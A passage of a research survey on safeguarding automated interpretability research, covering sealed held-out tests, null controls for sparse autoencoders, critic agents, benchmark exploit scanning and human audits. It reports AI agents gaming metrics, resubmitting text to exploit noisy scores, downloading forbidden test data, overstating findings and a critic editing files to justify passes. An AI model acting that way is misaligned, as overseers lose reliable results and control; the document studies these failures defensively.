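With a step of 0.05 and a record of 0.70, an agent that submits a candidate scoring 0.73 sees only 0.70. A candidate scoring 0.76 sets a new record of 0.75. The record can rise at most about 20 times, however many candidates the agent tries, which limits how much the agent can learn about the tests. In the example with random guesses, the agent would see only the old record for most lists, so it could not tell which half to keep.

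For $k$ submissions and $n$ test examples, the Ladder's error is at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. Blum and Hardt prove that no method can do better than order $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) reduced the error to order $1/n^{0.4}$ by adding randomness. Ignoring the logarithms, halving the error takes eight times as many test examples with the original Ladder, 5.7 times as many with the randomised one, and four times as many at the theoretical limit.

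The Ladder hides every improvement smaller than its step, so an agent would get no credit for the small gains that Chanin considers essential to progress on SAEs. Blum and Hardt have a version that sets the step automatically, but it would also hide any improvement that isn't statistically significant.

According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), if one participant has $M$ accounts, the number of tests needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $M$. Nine agents that shared their results but each had their own Ladder would therefore need about nine times as many tests as one agent. They could avoid this by sharing a single Ladder.

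It is unclear how often ordinary research needs such protection. When Blum and Hardt deliberately attacked an ordinary leaderboard, its scores quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder's were only slightly biased. On real submissions from a Kaggle competition, the two leaderboards did not differ significantly, because the participants had overfitted very little. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* likewise found that research agents often don't overfit unless someone steers them towards it. The worst case matters more for agents that look for ways to extract answers. For a small held-out set, the safest choice is still to score one final candidate and tell the agent nothing.

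### Hiding whole tasks from the agent

One proposal for automating interpretability hides the evaluation tasks from the research agent, so that it cannot write their answers into its method. The agent develops a method for interpreting a model, such as a new way to train an SAE. The method runs on the model once, before anyone has chosen a task, and saves its results. A separate agent then attempts a set of tasks with and without these results. The research agent's reward depends on how much the results improve the other agent's answers and how much computing time they save.

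A suitable task is to answer a question about the model's behaviour that takes a lot of resources to settle by experiment, but whose answer researchers can check. One such task is to predict which of several training examples would improve the model most. Researchers can find the right answer by training on each example in turn, and a method that reveals how the model works might make those training runs unnecessary. Another is to estimate how well the model could perform with the best possible prompt. The proposal excludes tasks that need a language model as judge, because an agent could raise its score by exploiting the judge's biases.

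The proposal measures usefulness directly instead of through proxies such as reconstruction error. It also makes narrow tools less rewarding, because a probe trained to detect one concept will rarely help with an unknown task. A probe that detects the model's confidence in general might still help with several.

But after each round, the outlined algorithm uses the average reward on the hidden tasks to update the research agent and to choose the best method so far. The agent never reads the tasks, but over many rounds it can still adapt to them. A true held-out score would therefore need further tasks that nobody uses until the end. The proposal does call for separate training, validation and test tasks, and estimates that about 25 tasks would be enough. An even three-way split would leave only about eight for the final test, so one unusual task could change the result considerably.

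Good results would not guarantee understanding either. The proposal estimates a 25% chance of ending up with a collection of task-specific tools that offer no systematic insight, and another 15% chance that methods that treat the model as a black box beat interpretability on every task.

### An SAE search with a sealed final evaluation

*The Agentic Scientist*, a system from the company Sakana AI that runs teams of research agents, has tried a simpler design on SAEs. The agents could change almost anything about how an SAE works or learns, and every design had to work on two language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B-IT. For each model, the evaluation code trained SAEs with 4,096 entries at two levels of sparsity, an average of 32 and 128 active entries. It compared them with two standard designs, TopK and BatchTopK. The search score was

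$$\min_{\text{model family}} \ \text{mean}\left[\ln\frac{E_{\text{reference}}}{E_{\text{candidate}}}\right],$$

where $E$ is the reconstruction error on text kept out of training, the reference is the better of the two standard designs, and the mean covers both levels of sparsity. A design that halved the error on Pythia but cut it by only 10% on Gemma would score about 0.11, since only the weaker result counts. The designs also had to keep to the sparsity limit, use at least 5% of their entries and preserve the language model's predictions nearly as well as the references.

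To protect its test data, the task gave the agents' code only training activations. After training, that code had to export the encoder as a fixed sequence of simple operations, which the evaluation code then ran on the test data.

After the search, the chosen design was retrained from scratch for a final evaluation that the agents could not use to guide their work. The retraining used different documents, twice as much data and two random seeds. The evaluation added two tests that were not part of the search score, sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), both based on biographies.

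In October 2026, *The Agentic Scientist* described in detail one of Claude Opus 5's designs from this task. The researchers highlighted it because an AI reviewer had given its paper the highest rating. The encoder goes over each activation twice to explain what remains, then refines the coefficients in four more steps. Held-out reconstruction error was 28.8% to 53.8% lower than with the standard designs, but training took about 40 times as long and TPP got worse. *The Agentic Scientist* concludes that the better reconstruction does not establish better interpretability.

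The improvement in reconstruction is probably not due to luck or overfitting to one model, because it held on new text, across new training runs and in two model families. But on SynthSAEBench-16k, matching pursuit improved reconstruction while learning less accurate features, and the drop in TPP suggests that the same may have happened here.

TPP is weak evidence for this, however. In Chanin's audit, its usual version had almost no correlation with dictionary quality, so a better dictionary could also have received a lower TPP score. The result would be more informative if the final evaluation had included a metric that researchers had already checked against known features. TPP also had no effect on whether a design passed the final evaluation, which required lower reconstruction error in every case. Unless researchers decide before the search what they will do if the held-out metric disagrees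 with the search metric, they can report the disagreement and keep the design.

### Blind spots that both scores share

A held-out test usually has the same weaknesses as the search test if both are of the same kind. For example, if the random texts used in the search can't show that the label "nature and landscapes" is too broad for a river-bank feature, new random texts can't either.

Singh and colleagues' held-out tests exposed recited answers, but HingeEBM could still pass many of them even though the printout omitted its second predictor. More tests of the same kind would have measured its score more precisely without revealing what was missing.

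A different kind of metric can catch failures that the search metric misses if it depends on something the search metric ignores. Sparse probing would not have detected Chanin's shuffled dictionary even with new texts, but RAVEL did. So an agent that searches with sparse probing needs a held-out test like RAVEL more than another hundred data sets for sparse probing.

All these tests still rely on the assumption that a good explanation of a model is a dictionary of separate features. If a model stores some information in another form, an SAE could do well on every test and still miss it. The proposal with hidden tasks avoids this assumption by rewarding any method that helps with the tasks, but it can test only for the kinds of understanding that those tasks require. Its author doubts that methods developed on short texts would find a goal that a model pursues over much longer ones. Holding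 out more short tasks would not help, because none of them would reward a method for finding such a goal.

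## Adversarial checks

An adversarial check is a test designed to make a specific claim fail. A held-out test shows whether a result carries over to new data, but it can miss any fault that the search test also misses. For example, an agent might report that its SAE has found concepts that a language model learned in training. An adversarial check would apply the same method to an untrained network. If it finds equally convincing concepts there, the SAE's concepts are no longer good evidence for the claim, however well the SAE did on new texts.

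Four kinds of check suit automated interpretability:

| Check | Input | Procedure | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null control | A network or SAE with nothing to find | Score it in the usual way | A score that should be low |
| Causal test | An explanation and the model | Change the component and compare the model's answer with the prediction | A success rate, or a counterexample |
| Critic agent | A plan, code and report | Rerun the work and look for faults | A list of faults |
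| Benchmark test | The evaluation code | Try to score well without doing the task | A score that should be near zero |

### Null controls

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions shown, because it did not correct for the number of places tested. In interpretability, the usual equivalent of the dead salmon is a network with the same architecture as the model being studied but random weights. A probe on one such network could partly predict whether film reviews were positive or negative.

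To turn this into a significance test, researchers can score $m$ randomised networks and count how many, $r$, do at least as well as the trained one. The standard p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+r}{1+m}.$$

If none of 19 random networks matches the trained one, $p$ is 0.05. With a single random network, $p$ cannot fall below 0.5.

The meaning of a low p-value depends on the choice of null. If researchers keep a model's embeddings (the vectors that first represent each token) and randomise everything else, they can test whether the concept was already present in the embeddings. Comparing the model with a partly trained copy shows whether the concept appeared late in training. Randomly rotating the activations preserves the information in them but mixes the neurons, so it shows whether a finding concerns individual neurons.

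*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) discusses two older checks for methods that highlight the important parts of an input. One randomises the model's weights and the other retrains the model on shuffled labels. In both cases, the highlighting should change. Passing these checks is only a minimum requirement, because a method can pass both and still be of no practical use.

### Good explanations of random transformers

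The best-known null control for SAEs comes from Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on three randomised versions of each model. They redrew every weight at random in the first, redrew all weights except the embeddings in the second, and used the model before any training as the third. For comparison, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so a repeated token had a different embedding each time.

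A language model wrote explanations for 100 features from each SAE. It was then given texts with some tokens marked, and used the explanation to judge whether the marks showed where the feature activated. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while those for the noise version were close to chance. The SAEs' reconstruction metrics for the trained and randomised models also looked much more like each other than like those for the noise version.

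On the smallest models, the randomised versions did score lower. An earlier study of one-layer transformers also found that explanation scores could separate trained models from random ones. A metric can therefore pass its null control on a small model and fail it on a larger one, so researchers need to repeat the control on the model they study.

Random networks may do well because they still give each word a consistent vector, which lets an SAE learn features that respond to single words. In an untrained Pythia model, one feature activated on the word "trainers" in texts about tennis lessons, medical simulators and running shoes. A label that named the word would predict the activations well, although the network had learned nothing about these subjects.

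Heap and colleagues found a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

A feature that responds only to the token "trainers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, but stayed lower in the randomised models.

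Entropy would be a poor search score by itself, because the noise version also had high entropy. An agent could raise entropy with features that respond to unrelated words. The trained model differed in having a group of features with both high entropy and good explanations. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average explanation score fails to show anything extra that SAEs learn from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing extra.

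### Random parts inside the SAE

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found the same problem with GPT-2, where features from a version with random weights could also get high explanation scores. But those features did not reappear when the researchers retrained the SAE with another seed. The study therefore proposes reproducibility as a second signal. Reproducibility is not enough on its own, because many features of trained models also change between seeds.

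Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE. They fixed either the directions of the dictionary entries or the encoder weights that largely determine when each entry activates, and trained the rest. A milder version let the directions move but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. They report that these baselines matched fully trained SAEs on explanation scores (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing with RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72).

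The RAVEL result matters because RAVEL had exposed Chanin's shuffled dictionary and sparse probing had not. However, the match on RAVEL comes from the milder version, which is a doubtful null because its entries can still learn a good deal. An entry that starts perpendicular to a real feature can turn by about 37 degrees without breaking the 0.8 limit, which is enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature.

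With fully random directions, RAVEL scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained SAE, and a random encoder scored 0.63. Reconstruction fell further, from 0.85 to about 0.6. RAVEL scores do separate a trained SAE from a fully random one, but by less than one might hope. Sparse probing does worse, since random directions scored 0.70 at one level of sparsity, the same as the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, because a few of its tens of thousands of entries will match almost any concept by chance.

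*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) used labelled images to compare trained SAEs with two controls, an untrained SAE and random activations. Three of its metrics passed this check, with clearly lower scores for both controls. But CKNNA, which measures whether the same inputs are similar in two representations, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. An agent optimising CKNNA might therefore get its best score by leaving the SAE untrained.

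*The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looks for features directly in a model's raw dimensions, also largely passed. Trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84 and random ones 0.60 to 0.68. The gap is wide, but the study used only one random seed.

A null control can also correct a claim without overturning the finding. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect changes from fine-tuning that exceeded the usual variation between training runs. When the researchers replaced the SAE with random directions, they could still detect the changes clearly. They kept the finding about fine-tuning but stopped describing it as evidence about SAE features.

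### Causal tests and counterexamples

A null control tests the method as a whole, but researchers can also test a single explanation by deriving a prediction from it and looking for a case where the prediction is wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) did this for explanations that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL.

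Suppose the explanation is "this neuron represents years". The causal test works as follows:

1. Choose a task that depends on the concept and that the model always gets right, such as completing "The year after 2023 is" with "2024".
2. Run the model on "The year after 1999 is" and record the neuron's activation.
3. Run it on the sentence about 2023, but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
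4. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change to "2000". If the answer is still "2024", the test counts against the explanation.
5. Repeat this with many pairs of years and report how often the answer changes as predicted.

The search for counterexamples uses two sets of sentences. For the first set, a language model lists words that fit the explanation and writes a sentence containing each one. The researchers then check whether the neuron activates. A neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on a sentence about a Wednesday music class but not on one about Thursday shopping. For the second set, the researchers search a large body of text for sentences that activate the neuron, then check whether they fit the explanation. The same neuron also activated on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

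Huang and colleagues tested 300 explanations that had all scored at least 0.8 on the original prediction test. Neurons activated on 64% of the texts that fitted their explanations, and only 50% of the texts that activated them fitted the explanations. Among these explanations, the original and new scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.1). The new test is strict because it counts even the weakest activation, whereas the explanations mainly described strong ones.

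The original test missed these errors because it used only five strongly activating texts and five random ones. As in the river-bank example, such texts rarely show that a label is too broad or too narrow.

The causal tests found little or no evidence that the neurons represented the concepts in their explanations. This may be due as much to the focus on single neurons as to flaws in the explanations. If a model represents the year across hundreds of neurons, changing one of them will rarely change the answer.

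An intervention can still separate explanations that other tests cannot. Some systems describe an activation in a sentence and check the sentence by having another model reconstruct the activation from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses three descriptions that this test could not tell apart. Only one predicted what the model would do if someone altered the activation, so altering it would have distinguished that description from the other two.

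Causal tests can also give false results. Knocking out an important component may change nothing, because another part of the network compensates. Several incompatible explanations may also pass the same test, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which causal methods produced explanations even for random networks. Causal tests therefore need a null control too. One research agent claimed to have found the circuit that a model uses for unanswerable questions. Knocking out that circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of knocking out random components, which contradicted the claim.

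### MechEvalAgent

That contradiction came to light through MechEvalAgent, a critic that Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues built in Chenhao Tan's group at the University of Chicago (*The Story is Not the Science*, 2026). It runs on Claude Code and checks an interpretability project's plan, code, data and final report against yes-or-no checklists, giving reasons for each verdict.

The coherence checks compare the plan, code, results and conclusions. In one project, a research agent wrote that its experiments "strongly supported" a circuit for the IOI task, although the circuit's measured performance was −4.2% of the full model's.

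For reproducibility, MechEvalAgent first checks that the code runs and works as described in the project. The same model then repeats the experiment in a new session from the plan and code, without seeing the report. A separate agent compares the two sets of results, which should agree within 5%. In a project on acronyms, the correlation was 0.66 in the report but 0.72 in the repeat. The research agent had used only the first 20 examples without reporting this, and the human reviewer missed the omission.

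The generalisability checks test whether the finding also holds for a new model or new inputs, and whether any new method works on a similar task. The critic has up to three attempts to find a suitable case, and one success is enough to pass. This is lenient, because a mechanism that appears in only one of three other models may not be general.

Bai and colleagues tested the critic on 30 projects. Research agents produced 20 of them, half repeating published work and half answering open questions, and people produced the other ten. Three of the researchers reviewed the projects with the same checklists, one reviewer per project. The critic ran three times, and an item counted as passed only if it passed every time.

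| | Number of faults |
|---|---|
| Found by both | 67 |
| Found only by people | 20 |
| Found only by MechEvalAgent | 51 |

The critic therefore missed 23% of the faults that people found. Its false-alarm rate is harder to determine because it depends on how many of the 51 extra faults were real. If none were, 43% of the critic's complaints were false alarms. If all were, it found 118 of the 138 known faults, while people found only 87. The reviewers rated its evaluations above 4.7 out of 5, which suggests that many of the 51 were real, but they gave these ratings after reading the critic's reasons.

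Bai and colleagues also report more than 80% agreement between the critic and the reviewers, or 89.4% when an item counted as failed only if two of three runs failed it. These percentages are less impressive than they look. If the counts in the table refer to checklist items, the critic disagreed with the reviewers on 71 items, while one that passed everything would have disagreed on 87.

Running the code clearly helped the critic. When Bai and colleagues gave it only the report, or let it read the code but not run it, agreement fell to about 45% on average, partly because it failed too many items. The full critic, by contrast, was reluctant to fail an item when the checklist was ambiguous, and in early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass. Stricter prompts and limits on file access mostly stopped this.

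In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the project, Tan (2025) said that his group did not know how to evaluate the critic. One approach would be to plant known faults in sound projects, such as the undisclosed use of only a subset of the data, and count how many the critic finds. Any faults it reported in the unaltered projects would be false alarms.

### A critic that attacks the tool

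A critic can also attack a tool instead of a report. After Claude's SAE design did very well on SynthSAEBench-16k, a researcher proposed that another Claude search for versions of the benchmark on which the design breaks or does worse than the baselines. The second agent could change which features occur together or how rare the rarest ones are, and it would list the settings where the design fails.

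Under the proposal, the settings should stay within reasonable limits, since any SAE will fail if features overlap enough. Testing a standard SAE on the same setting helps show whether a failure comes from a weakness in the design or from the difficulty of the setting.

The critic's search can turn up results that are only luck, just as the search for a better SAE can. If the critic tries 100 settings where both designs are equally good, seed noise alone will make the new one appear to lose by about 0.0075 in F1 on the worst of them. A failure should therefore count only if it recurs with new seeds.

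### Testing the benchmark first

Researchers can also look for faults in a benchmark before an agent starts to optimise it. A team at Berkeley built an automated scanner for this and audited eight well-known benchmarks for AI agents. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team's exploit agent scored 100%, or nearly 100%, on six of them without solving a single task.

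*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes the scanner, BenchJack, and a wider audit that found at least one major flaw in each of ten benchmarks. Alternately finding and repairing exploits reduced the hackable share to below 10% within three rounds, except on benchmarks with fatal design flaws.

The same test would suit interpretability metrics, though none of this work involved them. In Singh and colleagues' search, agents could read the expected answers, the kind of fault a scan should find. Researchers could also submit entries that deserve no credit, such as an SAE with a shuffled dictionary or a set of labels that all read "supports the task". If one of these scores well, the metric needs to be fixed before any search begins.

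Even a small share of remaining exploitable tasks can matter. If 8% of a benchmark's tasks are still exploitable and an agent honestly solves 70% of all tasks, it could gain 2.4 points by exploiting the ones it would otherwise fail. In Pando, the agent's lead over the best existing method in new scenarios was only 1.4 points. A scan also finds only the exploits that the scanning model can detect, so researchers would need to repeat it when they switch to a stronger research agent.

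### When the check becomes a target

The main objection to adversarial checks is that Goodhart's law applies to them too. Once an agent learns the result of a check, it can work on passing the check. Take a critic that misses 23% of faulty results, and an agent that submits one faulty result after another until one passes. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ results gets through is

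$$1-0.77^n,$$

which is 54% after three attempts and 93% after ten. An agent doesn't have to intend this. It only has to keep whatever passes.

An agent could also game null controls. If the search score were the gap between a method's scores on a trained network and a random one, the agent could widen the gap without improving the explanations of the trained network, by making the method worse on random networks. For instance, the method could leave unlabelled any feature that responds to a single word.

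A critic from the same model family may also share the research agent's errors. Two critics that each miss 23% of faults independently would together miss about 5%, but two that miss the same faults would still miss 23%. MechEvalAgent repeats experiments with the same model, so it might misread an ambiguous plan the same way the original agent did. In Chen and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and reviewed it.

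One response is to limit what the agent learns from the critic by giving it a single verdict on the whole project, since a list of faults would show it exactly what to change. Bai and colleagues regard detailed reasons as a strength because they can help to improve research agents. Both views have merit. If the critic objects that a result has no error bars, a careful agent will repeat the experiment and may discover that the effect was noise, but an agent optimising only to pass may try analyses until it finds one with small error bars.

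Using a critic from a different developer should help with blind spots that come from training. Even two models from one developer can differ usefully. In Singh and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 declined to answer some questions on which GPT-4o had guessed. Bai and colleagues used only Claude Code and left combinations of models to future work. But a different model cannot detect evidence that the project leaves out. Checks that produce a number by running code depend less on the critic's judgement. For example, any competent model that reran the acronym experiment on the full data should have obtained about 0.72.

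The most reliable defence is to run some checks only once, after the search has ended, so that the agent cannot adapt to them. The faulty result in the example then has a 23% chance of passing instead of 93%. The drawback is that researchers may find a fault only after days of work. If they then restart the search and reuse the same check, they feed its result back themselves, only more slowly. They could instead use null controls that need little compute during the search, and keep a different null control, a causal test and a critic the agent has not encountered for the end.

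## Human spot audits

In a spot audit, a person closely reads a sample of an agent's runs or results. Critics and held-out tests mostly catch faults that someone anticipated, while a reader may notice one that nobody thought to test for. Singh and colleagues, for example, found the recited test answers by reading printouts. But an autoresearch loop can run a hundred experiments in a night, too many for anyone to read closely. An audit's value therefore depends on which runs the auditor reads and how reliably they recognise faults.

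### What an auditor can inspect

| Material | Faults it can reveal | Faults it rarely reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | Conclusions that don't follow from the stated results | Omitted or invented results |
| Code | Stored answers, hidden components | How many attempts came before |
| Logs | Repeated submissions, forbidden downloads, failed experiments | Subtle errors in a calculation |
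| Printed output, such as an equation | Recited test answers | A second predictor that the printout leaves out |
| Explanations, next to example texts | Labels that are too broad or too narrow | Whether the model uses the feature |

The agent's own report is the weakest evidence. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, cite a study of scientific workflows in which 641 of 849 failed runs still ended with a message that the work was complete. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) warns that an AI reviewer that sees only the paper cannot tell whether the agent invented its ablation studies, which remove part of a method to see what that part contributes. A human auditor who sees only the paper could not tell either.

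Records of the work help auditors a great deal. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a test in which an auditor looked for hidden flaws in the methods of AI research systems. The auditor was right 81.5% of the time with the records, but only 53.7% of the time with the manuscript alone, which is hardly better than guessing on that balanced data set. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), this auditor was a language model, so the results are better evidence of the value of logs and code than of the skill of human readers.

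Logs can also reveal misconduct that leaves no trace in the final result. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that downloaded held-out test data despite instructions to avoid it. Its logs showed the round in which this happened. Because the system saves its state at every step, the researchers could restore an earlier version, tighten the controls and continue from there. Askarbekuly and colleagues kept a version history for every experiment, so a reader can follow the code from one change to the next and find any that deserve a close look, such as a one-line change that brings a large improvement.

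A person auditing explanations needs to see weak activations and close misses, as in the river-bank example, along with the texts that activate a feature most strongly.

### How many runs to read

Suppose the agent gamed a share $f$ of its runs, and a reader recognises a gamed run with probability $q$. Each randomly chosen run then has a probability $fq$ of exposing the gaming, so the chance of finding at least one case in $n$ runs is

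$$P = 1-(1-fq)^n.$$

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. At that rate, a reader who recognises every case needs to read 124 runs for a 95% chance of finding one, and a reader who recognises half the cases needs to read 249. The number of runs needed is about $3/(fq)$, where $f$ is the share of runs that contain cheating and $q$ is the share of those cases the reader recognises.

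The formula assumes that the search is much larger than the sample. If a search has 150 runs and the agent gamed four of them, the formula gives a sample of 111 runs for a perfect reader, but the correct number is 79, which is still more than half the search.

An audit that finds no gaming is only weak reassurance. If a reader who always spots gaming finds none in 30 runs, they can be 95% confident that the agent gamed less than about 10% of its runs. If the reader catches only half of the gamed runs they audit ($q = 0.5$), this limit rises to 19%.

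Readers can also flag honest runs by mistake. If a reader flags half the gamed runs and 5% of the honest ones, then at $f=2.4\%$ only about 20% of the flagged runs are gamed. Someone therefore needs to check each flagged run before acting on it.

In practice, $q$ may be low because the evidence is a tiny part of a long record. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) presents 169 transcripts of agents doing machine learning research. The median transcript had over a million characters and 264 commands, and the median number of commands that involved gaming was one. Reading a million characters at 250 words a minute takes about 11 hours, so reading 124 such transcripts would take almost 1,400 hours.

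Skimming doesn't reduce the total amount of reading. A reader who looks at a random fifth of each transcript will see a single bad command only a fifth of the time, so they will need 623 transcripts instead of 124. They may also fail to recognise the command without the surrounding context.

### Choosing which runs to read

Auditors can find more by using the scores to decide what to read first:

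- runs whose search score rose much more than their held-out score, because the agent may have fitted the search tests;
- the largest jumps, because an exploit can raise the score all at once;
- the winners, because researchers will use them and because selection favours both luck and gaming.

The auditor can calculate held-out scores for this purpose without harming the held-out set, provided that the agent learns nothing about them.

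In an invented example, an agent games 10 of 400 runs. An auditor has time to read 20 runs and would recognise half of any gamed runs among them. The criteria above flag 20 runs, five of which are gamed.

| Runs the auditor reads | Gamed runs among them, on average | Gamed runs recognised, on average | Chance of recognising at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 at random | 0.5 | 0.25 | 22% |
| All 20 flagged | 5 | 2.5 | 97% |
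| 15 flagged, 5 random from the rest | 3.8 | 1.9 | 91% |

Targeted audits find ten times as many cases here only because the flags catch half the gamed runs. If the flags were no better than chance, targeted audits would find no more cases than random ones.

Auditors still need to read some runs at random, because the other five gamed runs are among the 380 that nobody flagged. HingeEBM, for example, could do well on both the development and held-out tests with its second predictor hidden, so its two scores need not diverge. An agent that raises its score through many small exploits would not produce a large jump either.

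An auditor who checks five random runs from the unflagged group has only about a 3% chance of finding a case the flags missed. If the auditor does this in 50 similar searches, the chance of finding at least one across the 250 runs rises to about 81%.

Estimating how common gaming is also requires reading randomly chosen runs. In the example, the agent gamed 25% of the flagged runs but 2.5% of all runs. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) reports its audits of flagged and randomly chosen records separately, because pooling them would overstate the error rate. To get a single figure, an auditor can weight each group's rate by the group's size.

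### Three runs that researchers found hard to judge

In August 2026, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, described three of its automated research projects in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study!* None of the projects optimised an interpretability metric, but they show how easily researchers can misjudge a run even with the full logs.

In each run, four to six Claude agents worked on a task, usually for about 16 hours, and submitted a couple of hundred findings. They could read one another's submissions, and a leaderboard showed each submission's score on a test that the team calls held out. These scores count as search scores in this report because the agents saw them.

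The team's best tool for analysing a run was the "check-in". The researchers copied an agent's conversation partway through the run and asked the copy what its goal was, and whether it would behave differently without competitors or a leaderboard. A judge model then rated how well the agent's stated goal and behaviour matched what the researchers wanted.

One task was to teach a model bundles of associated concepts, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in the missing ones. A researcher who knew the task well reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work, and the score had risen steadily. But when the team followed up low check-in ratings, they found that one agent had abandoned its own run to copy a competitor, and another had dismissed the public metric and optimised directly against the leaderboard test. A third agent had decided that its best scores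 differed mainly by luck, so it submitted more than ten near-identical versions, hoping that one would score high. The team concluded that this gaming had not reduced the overall quality of the run.

An auditor who read single submissions at random could easily have missed the repeated ones, because a near-copy of a good design looks like ordinary tuning unless the auditor also sees the others. For this kind of gaming, $q$ is close to zero for a single submission but much higher for a reader who goes through one agent's submissions in order. An audit should therefore include some agents' complete sequences of submissions.

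Another task was to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger) that would survive further training. The metric reached its maximum almost at once. The agents then devised harder tests and eventually found a method that worked. A second run with one fewer agent went much the same way. The team considers this its most successful run and thinks the agents did better work because they had no score left to raise. That is plausible, but one task isn't enough to tell whether the saturated metric or the nature of the task made the difference.

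Even this run was difficult to check, because the agents' language became harder to understand as the work went on. One submission's title included the phrase "completes the keying x meta 2x2". The team still had to verify that the work was as sensible as it seemed.

In the least successful run, agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions about AI safety were spreading to the field's researchers. Language models scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had noticed that the same text could score 5.75 or 3.0, so they kept resubmitting it, hoping for a higher score.

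The researchers tried to intervene by asking for new ideas, changing the scoring weights, and supplying a draft by a human colleague. The agents made a slightly larger edit, investigated the new scoring, and tested the colleague's draft, which scored poorly, but each time they went back to resubmitting. The team attributes this to the agents prioritising their original instruction to maximise the score. It also acknowledges that the task may have encouraged gaming by fixing the conclusion in advance.

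When the team repeated this task with another Claude model and no interventions, the agents again resubmitted identical text, and the researcher dismissed the whole run. Check-ins then revealed some real work. For example, one agent had restarted with no memory of the competition and begun collecting data from an online forum, though it went back to chasing the score after losing first place. The researchers had therefore judged this run too harshly, and another too generously.

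An agent can lie in its answers to a check-in, and asking how it would behave without a leaderboard gives it a hint about what the researchers suspect. The submissions are stronger evidence because they record what the agent did. Auditors can best use check-ins to decide where to start reading.

### Good ideas recorded as failures

Audits can also rescue ideas that an agent wrongly rejected. In its SAE search, Claude dismissed an idea after a bug had kept the experiment from testing it. When Chanin told it to check whether the code was running, Claude found the bug and repeated the experiment.

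Such an error can harm later rounds of a loop. Claude could read its earlier reports, so a wrongly reported failure might have discouraged it from trying the idea again. Auditors who look for large jumps or winning scores would probably miss the error, because a failed experiment has neither. There are also many failures to read. In Karpathy's two-day run, the agent discarded 680 of its 700 experiments.

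A simple script could narrow the search by flagging runs whose new score matches the old one to the last digit. This should happen when a change has no effect and the random seed stays the same. An auditor could read the flagged runs first, then a small random sample of failures to look for other bugs.

### How often people find the flaws

Queen and colleagues tested human auditors, though only eight of them. They took a paper generated from one of their agent's runs and inserted errors that misrepresented the code or logs. Each participant had an hour to find errors. Four had the paper and the code. The other four also had the run's full records and an audit agent, a language model that could search those records and rerun analyses.

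| | Paper and code | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Reports that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |
| Different inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |

Three of the four people with only the paper and code found none of the inserted errors. But the two groups had different records as well as different help, so the study cannot show how much the audit agent contributed. Some errors may have been impossible to confirm without the logs. The other problems participants reported may have been real flaws that the researchers had not inserted.

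*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which 25 people carried out 104 audits of up to 90 minutes each. They did not distinguish deliberately sabotaged projects from honest ones significantly better than chance (AUROC 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing).

Detection rates are similarly low in ordinary peer review. Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise trials in which reviewers found on average two of eight inserted weaknesses, about a third of ten major errors, and 2.6 of nine. Training helped only modestly. If auditors of research agents recognised 30% of gamed runs, they would need to check about 415 randomly chosen runs for a 95% chance of catching at least one at $f=2.4\%$. The comparison is rough because peer reviewers normally read a manuscript and not the logs behind it.

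Experts can also disagree about what counts as a flaw. In *Tampered ML* (2026), people with graduate-level training compared original experiments with versions containing an inserted flaw, with the differences highlighted. When they rejected a supposed flaw, they often did so because they saw the change as a legitimate alternative or a trade-off. Auditors of a research loop should therefore agree in advance on what counts as gaming, since trying several random seeds, for instance, may be good practice in one project and an exploit in another.

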